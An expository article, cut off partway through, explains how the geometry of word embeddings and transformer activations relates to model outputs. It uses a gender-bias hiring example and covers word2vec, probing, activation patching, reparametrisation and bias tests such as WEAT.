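# How the geometry of learned embedding spaces relates to the behaviour of the models that use them

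## Embedding spaces, and what it means for their geometry to explain behaviour

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a word, a text or an image. Current models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector, so each item is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training arranges the points so that the distances and angles between them carry meaning, and words that people use in similar ways end up near one another. Because the training data comes from people, the geometry can also reflect associations with gender, race and class. For example, the vector for an occupation may lie nearer to words for men than to words for women. Whether this geometry explains what a model does, such as how it ranks job applicants, depends on how the model uses the vectors to produce its output.

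### How a model learns vectors without labels

The best-known early method is word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its "skip-gram" version, which predicts the words just before and after each word in a large body of text. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the model has to predict "the", "man", "his" and "son" from the centre word "loves". Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text already contains the right answers and nobody has to label it.

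Each word w has one vector v(w) for its role as the centre word and another, u(w), for its role as a neighbour. The model gives a neighbour o the probability

p(o | w) = exp(u(o) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the dot product (·) multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Training shifts the vectors in small steps so that the neighbours that really occur become more probable. Two words that keep the same company therefore drift towards similar vectors. Image models learn from other targets, such as a hidden patch of a picture or the caption beside it.

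Word2vec produces static embeddings, one fixed vector per word. "Jordan" gets a single vector, whether the text concerns a job applicant or a country. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts from a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) but then changes it from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a "residual stream": every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

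h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector for "Jordan" can encode that "Dear" came before it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a network computes for a given input at a given layer. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, calls word vectors of this kind "contextualized". A static embedding depends only on the word, whereas an activation also depends on the sentence and the layer, so any claim about the geometry of activations has to specify the layer.

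### Angles, directions and projections

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

In an invented two-dimensional space, "she" is (3, 4), "he" is (−3, 4) and "nurse" is (4, 3). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine between "nurse" and "she" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and between "nurse" and "he" (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (6, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives a gender direction, d = (1, 0). In practice, researchers average over many words on each side before subtracting. The dot product of "nurse" and d is 4, which measures how far "nurse" extends along the gender direction. Subtracting 4d from "nurse"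 leaves (0, 3), whose cosine with both "she" and "he" is 0.8. This subtraction is the simplest form of erasure, which removes a concept's direction from the vectors. Here d lies along the first axis, but in a real model such a direction usually cuts across all the axes, so no single number in the vector represents the concept.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Part of its appeal comes from vector arithmetic. In an example from Mikolov and colleagues, "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands nearest to "Paris", as if the same step led from any country to its capital. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) quote the formulation that made the term popular, that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". They separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which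 covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. The strong version has known counterexamples. Days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle, which is a simple case of a manifold, a curved line or surface that holds the vectors for related concepts. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, a standard that "Gender is a direction in language models" does not meet.

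### Three routes from vectors to behaviour

Some systems make decisions directly from similarity. A search engine turns the query and every document into vectors and returns the documents with the highest cosine. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), which presents a Google model for text, images and other media, tests retrieval in this way. A recruiter could likewise rank applications by their cosine with the job advert. The geometry then fixes the ranking by definition, but a gender association in the embeddings doesn't always change that ranking. The dot product between an advert q and an application x splits into a part along the gender direction d, (q · d)(x · d), and a remainder. A name that shifts x along d changes this product only if q also has a component along d, although it can still change the cosine slightly by changing the length of x. A change in score alters the order only if it is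 larger than the gap to the next applicant.

In other systems, a trained classifier takes the vectors as input. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) feed ready-made word embeddings, held fixed, into a second model and train that model on a task such as detecting hate speech. A simple hiring classifier would compute a score w · x + b, where x is the application's vector and the weights w and constant b are learned from past decisions. Gender in x affects the score to the extent that w has a component along the gender direction, which depends on the past decisions as well as the embeddings. The geometry makes some patterns easy to learn and others hard, but it does not determine which ones the classifier learns.

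The remaining route is within a single network, where later layers process the vectors that earlier layers computed. For example, a language model that rates an application turns the applicant's name into activations, which may pass through dozens of layers before the model outputs a rating. The cosine similarity of two activations doesn't determine how similar the resulting outputs will be. Nearly parallel activations can lead to different outputs if they differ along a direction to which later layers are sensitive, and activations that are far apart can lead to the same output if later layers don't use the difference. Most of the hard questions about geometry and behaviour concern this route.

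### Four claims about one name

Suppose a language model rates applications for an engineering post on a scale of 1 to 10. Two applications are identical except that one applicant is called Emma and the other Jack. Saying that the model "has a gender association that affects hiring" can mean at least four things.

The claim that geometry explains behaviour can mean that an association is present in the geometry. For example, the vector for "Emma" might lie nearer to words for family life than the vector for "Jack" does. The evidence comes from the vectors alone, not from the model's outputs. Researchers compute cosines between many words and many names from two groups, then compare the result with what chance would give, for example by shuffling the names between the groups.

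A different claim is that the applicant's gender is decodable, meaning that a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the model's vectors, can recover it. The evidence would be a probe that predicts gender from the activations for several hundred applications and still succeeds on names absent from its training data. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) points out that decodability is always relative to a family of probes, because a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output signals contain an object's identity but need much further processing before a simple decoder can extract it. Researchers tend to prefer linear probes as a rough approximation of what the next stage of a network could extract. But Baker and colleagues stress that decoding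 can show only that the information is available, not that the system uses it.

To show that a direction is causally potent, an experimenter has to alter it and watch the output. One way is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Another is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for patching along a single direction v of length 1. With Emma's activation h(E), Jack's activation h(J), and their projections p(E) and p(J) onto v, the patched activation is

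h(E) + (p(J) − p(E)) v.

Emma's run is unchanged except that her position along v now matches Jack's. If her rating changes, and a shift of the same size in a random direction does not change it, then v has a causal effect on the rating.

A patch that changes the rating does not establish that the model uses gender when it rates applicants, as Makelov and colleagues show. In a toy version of their argument, the activation has two numbers, and the rest of the network uses only the second, so that raising it by 1 raises the rating by one point. Emma's activation is (1, 0) and Jack's is (−1, 0). The names differ only in the first number, so the two ratings are equal. Now suppose we patch Emma's run with Jack's along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 for Emma and −1/√2 for Jack, so the formula adds (−1, −1), and the patched activation is (0, −1). The rating drops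 by a point. The patch uses the difference between the names in the first number, which is causally disconnected from the output, to change the second, which is "dormant", meaning that it can move the output but does not ordinarily vary with the name.

The fourth claim is that the model uses the association in ordinary operation, when nobody intervenes. Testing this requires evidence about natural variation. An experimenter can first change the name in the text and see whether the rating changes. If it does, they can measure how much of that change passes through the proposed direction, for example by holding the activation's component along that direction constant while the name varies. They can also compare the patch with copying Jack's whole activation into Emma's run. In the toy case, the full copy yields (−1, 0) and leaves the rating unchanged, which shows that the diagonal patch's effect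 is an artefact. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison because patching a direction optimised for effect can change the output more than copying the whole activation does.

The inference can also fail in reverse, because removing a direction may leave the rating unchanged if other parts of the network compensate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for interventions generally. It also separates causal relevance from causal role, since we may know that a direction contributes to Emma's rating without knowing what the later layers compute from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds a similar limit in image models that count objects. Patching can show that the vector for one part of an image influences the predicted count, but not whether that vector carries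 reliable information about the count or merely passes on an intermediate signal. The paper therefore recommends asking both what information is present and what information the model uses.

### Encoding a group and encoding a stereotype

All four claims are ambiguous unless we specify what the vectors are supposed to encode. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish factual gender, as in the link between "woman" and "she", from stereotypical gender, as in the link between "nurse" and "she". A model that lost factual gender would make mistakes about ordinary English, so *Dual Debiasing* (2025) argues for removing stereotypical cues while keeping factual ones. Names fit neither category neatly. Veloso and Schütze count them as factual but caution that inferring a gender from a name can be inaccurate.

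In the hiring example, the model encodes a group if Emma's and Jack's activations have different projections onto a gender direction, which separates women from men. It encodes a stereotype if the gender direction is also tied to something that does not follow from group membership, such as technical skill or suitability for management. If the stereotype is about technical skill, the gender direction and the "technical skill" direction are not at right angles. A probe that recovers gender from applications is evidence only that the model encodes the group.

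Unequal treatment also does not require a stereotype in the embeddings. A classifier trained on past decisions in which employers turned women down can learn that prejudice from the labels. If the embeddings encode gender, the classifier can put a negative weight on the gender direction, even if the vectors associate women with nothing unfavourable.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Researchers measure bias in two ways. An intrinsic measure computes a score from the embedding vectors. The most common intrinsic measures are association tests, which compare how close two sets of words, such as women's and men's names, lie to two sets of attributes, such as family and career. An extrinsic measure computes a score from what a system does on a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a hiring classifier that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

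Intrinsic and extrinsic measures were easy to tell apart for static embeddings, because the vectors and the system that used them were separate objects. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, describe how this distinction became less clear. A language model produces text by itself, and some researchers began to count the probabilities it gives to stereotyped sentences as intrinsic, although these are outputs. Others called any score from before fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) intrinsic. The older usage is more helpful for questions about geometry, because a next-word probability already reflects everything the later layers did with the vectors. A link between that probability and some other behaviour therefore relates one output to another, and does not show what role the geometry played.

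## Theory: where the geometry comes from and when it fixes the output

An intrinsic measure can predict an extrinsic one only if something ties the vectors to the outputs. For simple models, researchers can derive the geometry from counts of which words occur together in the training text, so they know what an association in the vectors reflects. The link between vectors and outputs is looser, because two networks can give identical outputs for every input while the cosines inside them differ almost without limit. The way training works is the main thing that narrows this range.

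### What a dot product records

The skip-gram formula has a sum over the whole vocabulary, which is slow to compute at every training step, so word2vec usually uses negative sampling instead. For each real pair of a word w and a neighbour c, it draws k random words as fake neighbours, and the model learns to tell the real pairs from the fakes. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + exp(−v(w) · u(c))).

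In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products training is aiming for. Suppose a pair turns up n times in the text and m times among the fakes. The best estimate that such a pair is real is n / (n + m), and the dot product that produces this estimate is log(n / m). Since m is k times the number of pairs that chance alone would give, the result is

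v(w) · u(c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k.

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and log 8 (about 2.08) if they occur together eight times as often as that.

These dot products form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Training fits this table with the product of two much thinner ones, the word vectors and the neighbour vectors. The match can be exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions, so their models could only approximate the table. The errors fell mostly on rare pairs, where they add less to the training loss. With k = 5, the training objective was 39% from its optimum at 100 dimensions and 7% at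 1,000.

The formula gives a precise meaning to the gender direction. Take an occupation o, write down the equation for "he" and subtract the one for "she". Both log k and the overall frequency of the occupation cancel, which leaves

u(o) · (v(he) − v(she)) = log [ P(o | he) / P(o | she) ],

where P(o | he) is the share of the words around "he" that are o. Suppose "engineer" makes up 4 in every 10,000 words around "he" and 1 in every 10,000 around "she". The ratio is four, so the dot product is log 4, about 1.39. An occupation with equal rates gets 0, and one that is four times as common around "she" gets −1.39. It makes no difference if the text contains far more "he" than "she", because the rates are relative to each pronoun's own neighbours.

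In this idealised case, an occupation's position along "he minus she" measures the text but doesn't show why the text is that way. "Engineer" may be associated with "he" because most engineers in the articles are men, because journalists prefer to profile the men, or because some writers claim that women can't do the job. The position reflects only a ratio of two rates, so it can't distinguish factual from stereotypical gender.

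The derivation doesn't quite describe the scores that bias researchers compute. It pairs the pronouns' word vectors with the occupation's neighbour vector, but most researchers discard the neighbour vectors and compare word vectors with each other. They also use cosines, which divide by the vectors' lengths, so a fourfold ratio doesn't correspond to any fixed cosine.

### Which patterns survive compression

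Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, deal with the first of these problems by giving each word a single vector for both roles. They also replace word2vec's objective with an approximation that is accurate when dot products are small, and they choose particular weights for frequent and rare pairs. Training then fits the dot products between word vectors to a normalised co-occurrence matrix M*, whose entry for words i and j is

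M*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ].

The numerator is the actual rate minus the chance rate, and the denominator is the average of the two. Entries range from −2 to 2 and stay close to the PMI unless a pair's rate is very far from chance. If "engineer" occurs near "he" at twice the chance rate and near "she" at half of it, the entries are 2/3 and −2/3. Their difference is 1.33, close to the 1.39 that the logarithm gives. The "he minus she" result therefore holds approximately for the word vectors that people actually use.

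A model with 200 dimensions can't reproduce a matrix with 10,000 rows, so something has to go. M* splits into eigenmodes. Each eigenmode is a pattern that assigns a number to every word, and it comes with an eigenvalue, which measures how much the pattern contributes to the matrix. Karkada, Simon and colleagues prove that a model with d dimensions learns the d eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues. In the notation of a follow-up by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the coordinate of word i along dimension μ is

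W(i, μ) = Φ(i, μ) √|λ(μ)|,

where Φ(i, μ) is the word's number in eigenmode μ and λ(μ) is the eigenvalue. The solution is unique up to a rotation of the whole space, which changes no angle.

On Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns correspond to biography, government and geography. Training picks up the patterns one after another, strongest first. A contrast between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman" or "went" minus "going", combines a handful of strong patterns with noise from many weak ones. Adding dimensions to a model at first captures more of the shared signal, but later mostly adds noise. A gender direction averaged over word pairs is thus an estimate of a common component, and how noisy the estimate is depends partly on the number of dimensions in the embedding.

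Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their simplified model of it on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies and the simplified model solved 65.1%, so the simplified model is a good approximation, at least at this scale. A plain least-squares factorisation of the PMI matrix solved only 8.4%, because the PMI of words that almost never occur together approaches minus infinity and such pairs dominate the fit. For models that predict the next token, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

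### Months on a circle

Months are a cleaner test than occupations because the theory predicts their whole arrangement. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues start from the observation that, in Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, occur together about as often as November and December. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount barely changes the statistics.

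An invented example with four seasons shows how the symmetry produces a circle. Let the entry of M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, every row is the row above it shifted by one place:

spring: 1, 0, −1, 0
summer: 0, 1, 0, −1
autumn: −1, 0, 1, 0
winter: 0, −1, 0, 1

Multiplying by this matrix doubles two patterns, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), so both eigenvalues are 2. The scaling in the formula above then gives spring the coordinates (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1). These are four evenly spaced points on a circle, and their dot products reproduce the matrix exactly.

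The same thing happens with the twelve months. A matrix whose rows are cyclically shifted copies of one another always has sine and cosine waves as its eigenmodes, and if months co-occur less the further apart they are, the strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year. These two waves give each month its horizontal and vertical coordinates, which place the months on a circle. The next strongest pair completes two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The real curve has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles.

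Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory correctly predicts the shapes and their relative proportions but usually gets the absolute scale wrong. One exception is "May", whose static embedding sits off the circle of months because the word is also a verb. In Gemma, given the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades from layer to layer. Context can correct distortions that come from pair counts, but the theory doesn't yet describe how. The theory also explains only why the circle exists. To find out whether a model computes with such a circle, researchers have to intervene along it, as they have done for weekdays.

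Storan, Tolias and Miolane (October 2026) extended the result in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* from shifts to any group of symmetries, meaning any set of reshufflings of the words that one can combine and undo. If the co-occurrence statistics stay the same under the whole group, the group determines which basic patterns the embedding can contain, and the text determines only their relative strength. For instance, the chords in Bach's chorales keep roughly the same statistics when every chord moves up by the same interval, or when major and minor chords trade places in a certain way. They used this symmetry to predict two interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

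The reported cosine for ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, is 0.91, but this is a weaker test because the statistics were estimated from the model's own activations. For stars and other celestial objects, the theory predicts wave patterns on a sphere. Five of seven large language models show these patterns, while embeddings based on four astronomy books match the objects' true positions in the sky with an average cosine of only 0.55.

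If swapping every male word with its female counterpart left a text's statistics unchanged, "engineer" would occur at equal rates near "he" and "she", because the swap doesn't change "engineer" itself. Its dot product with "he minus she" would then be 0. The log ratio of 1.39 measures how far the real text departs from this gender symmetry for "engineer".

### Why deleting sentences may not delete an association

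An experiment by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues suggests that, even if the association between two words comes from co-occurrence, filtering out training sentences that contain both words may not remove it. They set every month–month entry in the matrix of co-occurrence statistics to the value it would have if the months were independent, although they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original month–month statistics, which were not in the edited matrix.

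The order of the months could still be recovered from other words. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August", so the words that accompany each month still indicate its place in the year. In a small version of the experiment, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

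The effect depends on compression. In the idealised theory, a model with as many dimensions as words would copy the zeros. A model with fewer dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows. If a thousand words are seasonal, they share a million entries of the matrix, and pairs of months account for only 144 of these. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues prove that, as the number of seasonal words grows, changing a fixed number of entries stops affecting the leading eigenmodes.

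Gender probably works in a similar way, since names, pronouns, titles and family words all carry it. If a developer deleted every sentence containing both "nurse" and "she", "nurse" would still appear near "her", "Mary" and "midwife". Earlier work cited by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues gives some direct support for this. In that work, "king" minus "queen" plus "woman" still led to "man" after all sentences containing a pair of words from the analogy were removed.

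Deleting a small set of well-chosen documents can have a large effect on an embedding's measured bias. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) traced a bias score back to individual documents. The score came from an association test and measured, in standard deviations, how much closer science words lie to male words and arts words to female words. Retraining an embedding once per document would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each removal. They subtracted the document's word pairs from the co-occurrence counts, calculated how far the vectors of the test words would move, and recomputed the score. To check the method, they removed sets of documents and retrained the embedding. The estimated changes correlated strongly with the actual ones, with r² of at least 0.985 in every configuration.

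Most articles in a twenty-year *New York Times* corpus had little effect on the gender-bias score of embeddings trained on it. But when Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that raised the score most, less than 1% of the corpus, the score of a word2vec embedding fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogies. Many of the articles that raised the score were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among the articles that lowered it.

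This is consistent with the result about months. Brunet and colleagues chose documents by their estimated effect on the vectors, including indirect effects, and some of the most influential articles contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but none of the words themselves. On a small Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten documents their method picked lowered the score by 40%, while removing the ten picked by a cruder method based on direct counts lowered it by 4%.

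The near-zero score is also limited evidence of a broad change in the embedding, because an association test depends on a few dozen words, and the vectors of rare words are easy to move. Many of the influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. How far a word moved correlated strongly with its rarity. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the score of a GloVe embedding. Such a deletion might leave the associations of most other words largely intact, and the test wouldn't detect this.

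### The same outputs from different angles

Suppose the origin of an association is clear and nobody has removed it. Whether it affects anything depends on what reads the vectors. Let h be an activation and W the matrix that reads it, so that the output scores are Wh. Now pick any invertible matrix A, replace every activation h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The new scores are

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

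The output stays the same for every input, but the cosines between activations generally change. They are guaranteed to stay the same only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

For example, two applications might have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. If the second number encodes the applicant's gender and the read-out adds the two numbers, the scores are 1 and 2. If A shrinks the second axis tenfold, the activations become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and their cosine rises to 0.995, but the scores stay the same because the read-out multiplies the second number by 10 to compensate. Stretching the axis tenfold instead lowers the cosine to 0.1, and the read-out can again compensate to keep the scores the same. The applicant with the higher gender coordinate gets an extra point in every version, but an auditor who saw only the cosines could conclude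 that the model barely distinguishes the applicants or that it treats them as almost unrelated, depending on the version.

The geometry therefore fixes the output only for a given readout. Systems that rank by cosine are the exception. They have no W to compensate for A, so applying A to the vectors can change the ranking.

This freedom exists in word2vec too. The training objective depends only on products of word vectors with neighbour vectors, so the loss stays the same if we apply an invertible matrix A to all the word vectors and its inverse transpose to all the neighbour vectors. The log ratio derived earlier also stays the same, because it pairs a word vector with a neighbour vector, but the cosine between two word vectors can change. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show that the training procedure restricts this freedom. If the two tables of vectors start out balanced, gradient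 descent keeps them balanced, and the only freedom left is rotation, which doesn't change cosines.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models that predict what users will like from the product of two learned tables of vectors. Developers penalise large values to prevent overfitting. If the penalty applies only to the product, each dimension of one table can grow while the same dimension of the other shrinks by the same factor, which changes the cosines between items but not the recommendations. With enough dimensions, one choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosines are unique, but they may still be a poor measure of similarity.

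In a transformer, the exchange is exact for the final vector, because a matrix multiplies that vector directly. At earlier layers, the vector passes through rescaling steps that depend on its length, so the exchange does not work for every A.

### Identical functions with arbitrary similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, developed the argument into a full theory for networks with two linear layers. The first layer maps an input x to a hidden vector W₁x, and the second maps that vector to the output W₂W₁x. They derived formulas for every pair of matrices W₁ and W₂ that achieves the lowest possible error on the training data, and asked what form the hidden vectors can take.

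A network's hidden vectors can be arranged in almost any way while the network still solves its task. In one demonstration, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, such as a tree of categories. Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. The similarities between items are then highly structured, but that structure is unrelated to the hierarchy the network has learned. Conversely, two networks can share the same hidden vectors and compute different things from them in the second layer.

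The training data fixes the geometry of some optimal networks. Those with the smallest total weights all have the same dot products between hidden vectors. The same is true of those that minimise the size of the hidden vectors and read-out weights together. Braun and colleagues therefore looked for what would favour such solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights favours them, because large hidden vectors and read-out weights amplify that noise. Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise don't, because both depend only on the function the network computes.

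The geometry of networks with nonlinear units can also be changed without changing their predictions. The team trained one on handwritten digits and then altered it so that its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Other alterations, such as adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are all zero, preserve the function exactly. In the hiring example, a developer could add a unit of this kind that responds strongly to women's names. Women's names would then move closer together in the hidden layer, and an association test might detect the change, but the model would make the same decisions as before.

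The proofs describe which networks are possible, not which ones training finds, so they don't show that the cosines in real models are arbitrary. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to favour compact solutions, and the digit network's hidden vectors reflected the classes before Braun and colleagues altered it. But this regularity comes from the training process, so it may differ between models trained in different ways. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's hidden vectors could predict another's depended more on which type of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats differences in bias scores between models as differences in behaviour.

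### Measuring distance by the output

If ordinary cosines can change while the output stays the same, one response is to define closeness through the read-out. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a "causal inner product" meant to put concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, at right angles. Each word y in the vocabulary has a read-out vector r(y), one row of W. Let C be the covariance matrix of these vectors, with every word weighted equally. The causal inner product of two read-out vectors r and r′ is rᵀC⁻¹r′.

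For activations, the matching product is hᵀCh′. Under this product, the squared distance between two activations is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between their scores for each word. Two activations are at distance 0 if they lead to the same output probabilities, and A cancels out of the formula. But the causal inner product weights every word equally in every context, even though after "He is my", a shift from "father" to "mother" matters a lot and the score of "carburettor" hardly matters.

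Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, let the measure vary with the context. Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities, and they measure the distance between two activations by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

For a small step δ away from h, this is approximately ½ δᵀC(h)δ, where C(h) is again a covariance matrix of the read-out vectors, now with each word weighted by its current probability. By this measure, a step along a gender direction is therefore long after "He is my" and short after "Two plus two is".

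The measure gives sensible results for the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose one of two possible outputs always scores 0 and the other's score is the vector's second number. The probabilities are 50/50 for the first vector and about 27/73 for the second, and the divergence is 0.12. When A shrinks the second axis and the read-out compensates, the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.995 but the divergence stays at 0.12. If the read-out used only the first number, which is 1 in both vectors, the divergence would be 0.

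This geometry isn't flat, which affects steering. The usual method takes the weights β of a linear probe, such as one for gender, and adds a multiple of β to the activation h. Park and colleagues argue that this mixes up two kinds of object, because β belongs with the vectors that read activations, not with the activations themselves. When the matrix A changes activations from h to Ah, a probe's weights have to change from β to (A⁻¹)ᵀβ to give the same readings. Adding a probe's weights to the activations therefore has a different effect on the output in each version of what is functionally the same model.

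Their alternative, dual steering, adds a multiple of β to the average read-out vector under the model's current probabilities, then finds the activation that produces the new average. Park and colleagues prove that, of all the activations with a given probe reading, this one has the output distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Under a further assumption about how the concept enters the probabilities, it also changes everything else as little as possible. After "He is my", for example, probability should move from "father" to "mother" while the probability of "friend" stays the same. In an example from Gemma-3-4B, they steered from plain verbs towards third-person forms. Ordinary steering moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The proof takes the probe as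 given, so if the probe has picked up something other than gender, dual steering will change that instead.

At the last layer, the KL distance between Emma's and Jack's activations is the difference between the model's two distributions over ratings. It predicts the difference in behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it, because the two are the same quantity. The vectors can add a breakdown of that difference by direction, for example how much of it remains once the two activations have the same position along a gender direction. The theory also covers only vectors that feed directly into a softmax. An activation in the middle of a network passes through every later layer, and no single matrix W can replace those layers, so a distance that reflects the output there depends on how they respond to each particular change.

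## Association tests: what they measure and how reliable they are

Most studies of bias in embeddings rely on ordinary cosine similarity, although two networks with the same outputs can have very different cosine similarities between their embeddings. Much of the later work uses or adapts methods from two papers, published in 2016 and 2017.

### A gender direction from ten word pairs

A single pair of words is a poor guide to gender because words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" has no matching use. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". They used a public 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of Google News articles. They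 took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, then computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that captures the most variation among them. This gender direction, g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other direction.

To score a whole embedding, they took n words that ought to be neutral and averaged the size of each word's cosine with g:

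DirectBias = (1/n) Σ |cos(w, g)|.

The result for 327 occupations was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues read as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. A direction picked at random in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05 on average. The score also ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether an embedding puts nurses on the female or the male side.

The signs mostly matched popular stereotypes. The most female occupations along the "she minus he" direction were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and the rank correlation between their judgments and the projections was 0.51, which is well above chance but leaves much of the ranking unexplained. The projections had a higher rank correlation, 0.81, with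 those from another embedding, which was trained on different text with GloVe, a method that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts.

Gender can also affect the distance between two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from "receptionist" and "softball" and rescaled both vectors, the similarity between them fell by 67%. Their method for debiasing embeddings uses the same subtraction.

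### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology. In the IAT, people use two keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are usually quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. The WEAT replaces reaction times with cosines between word vectors.

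WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets the score

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size is

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together).

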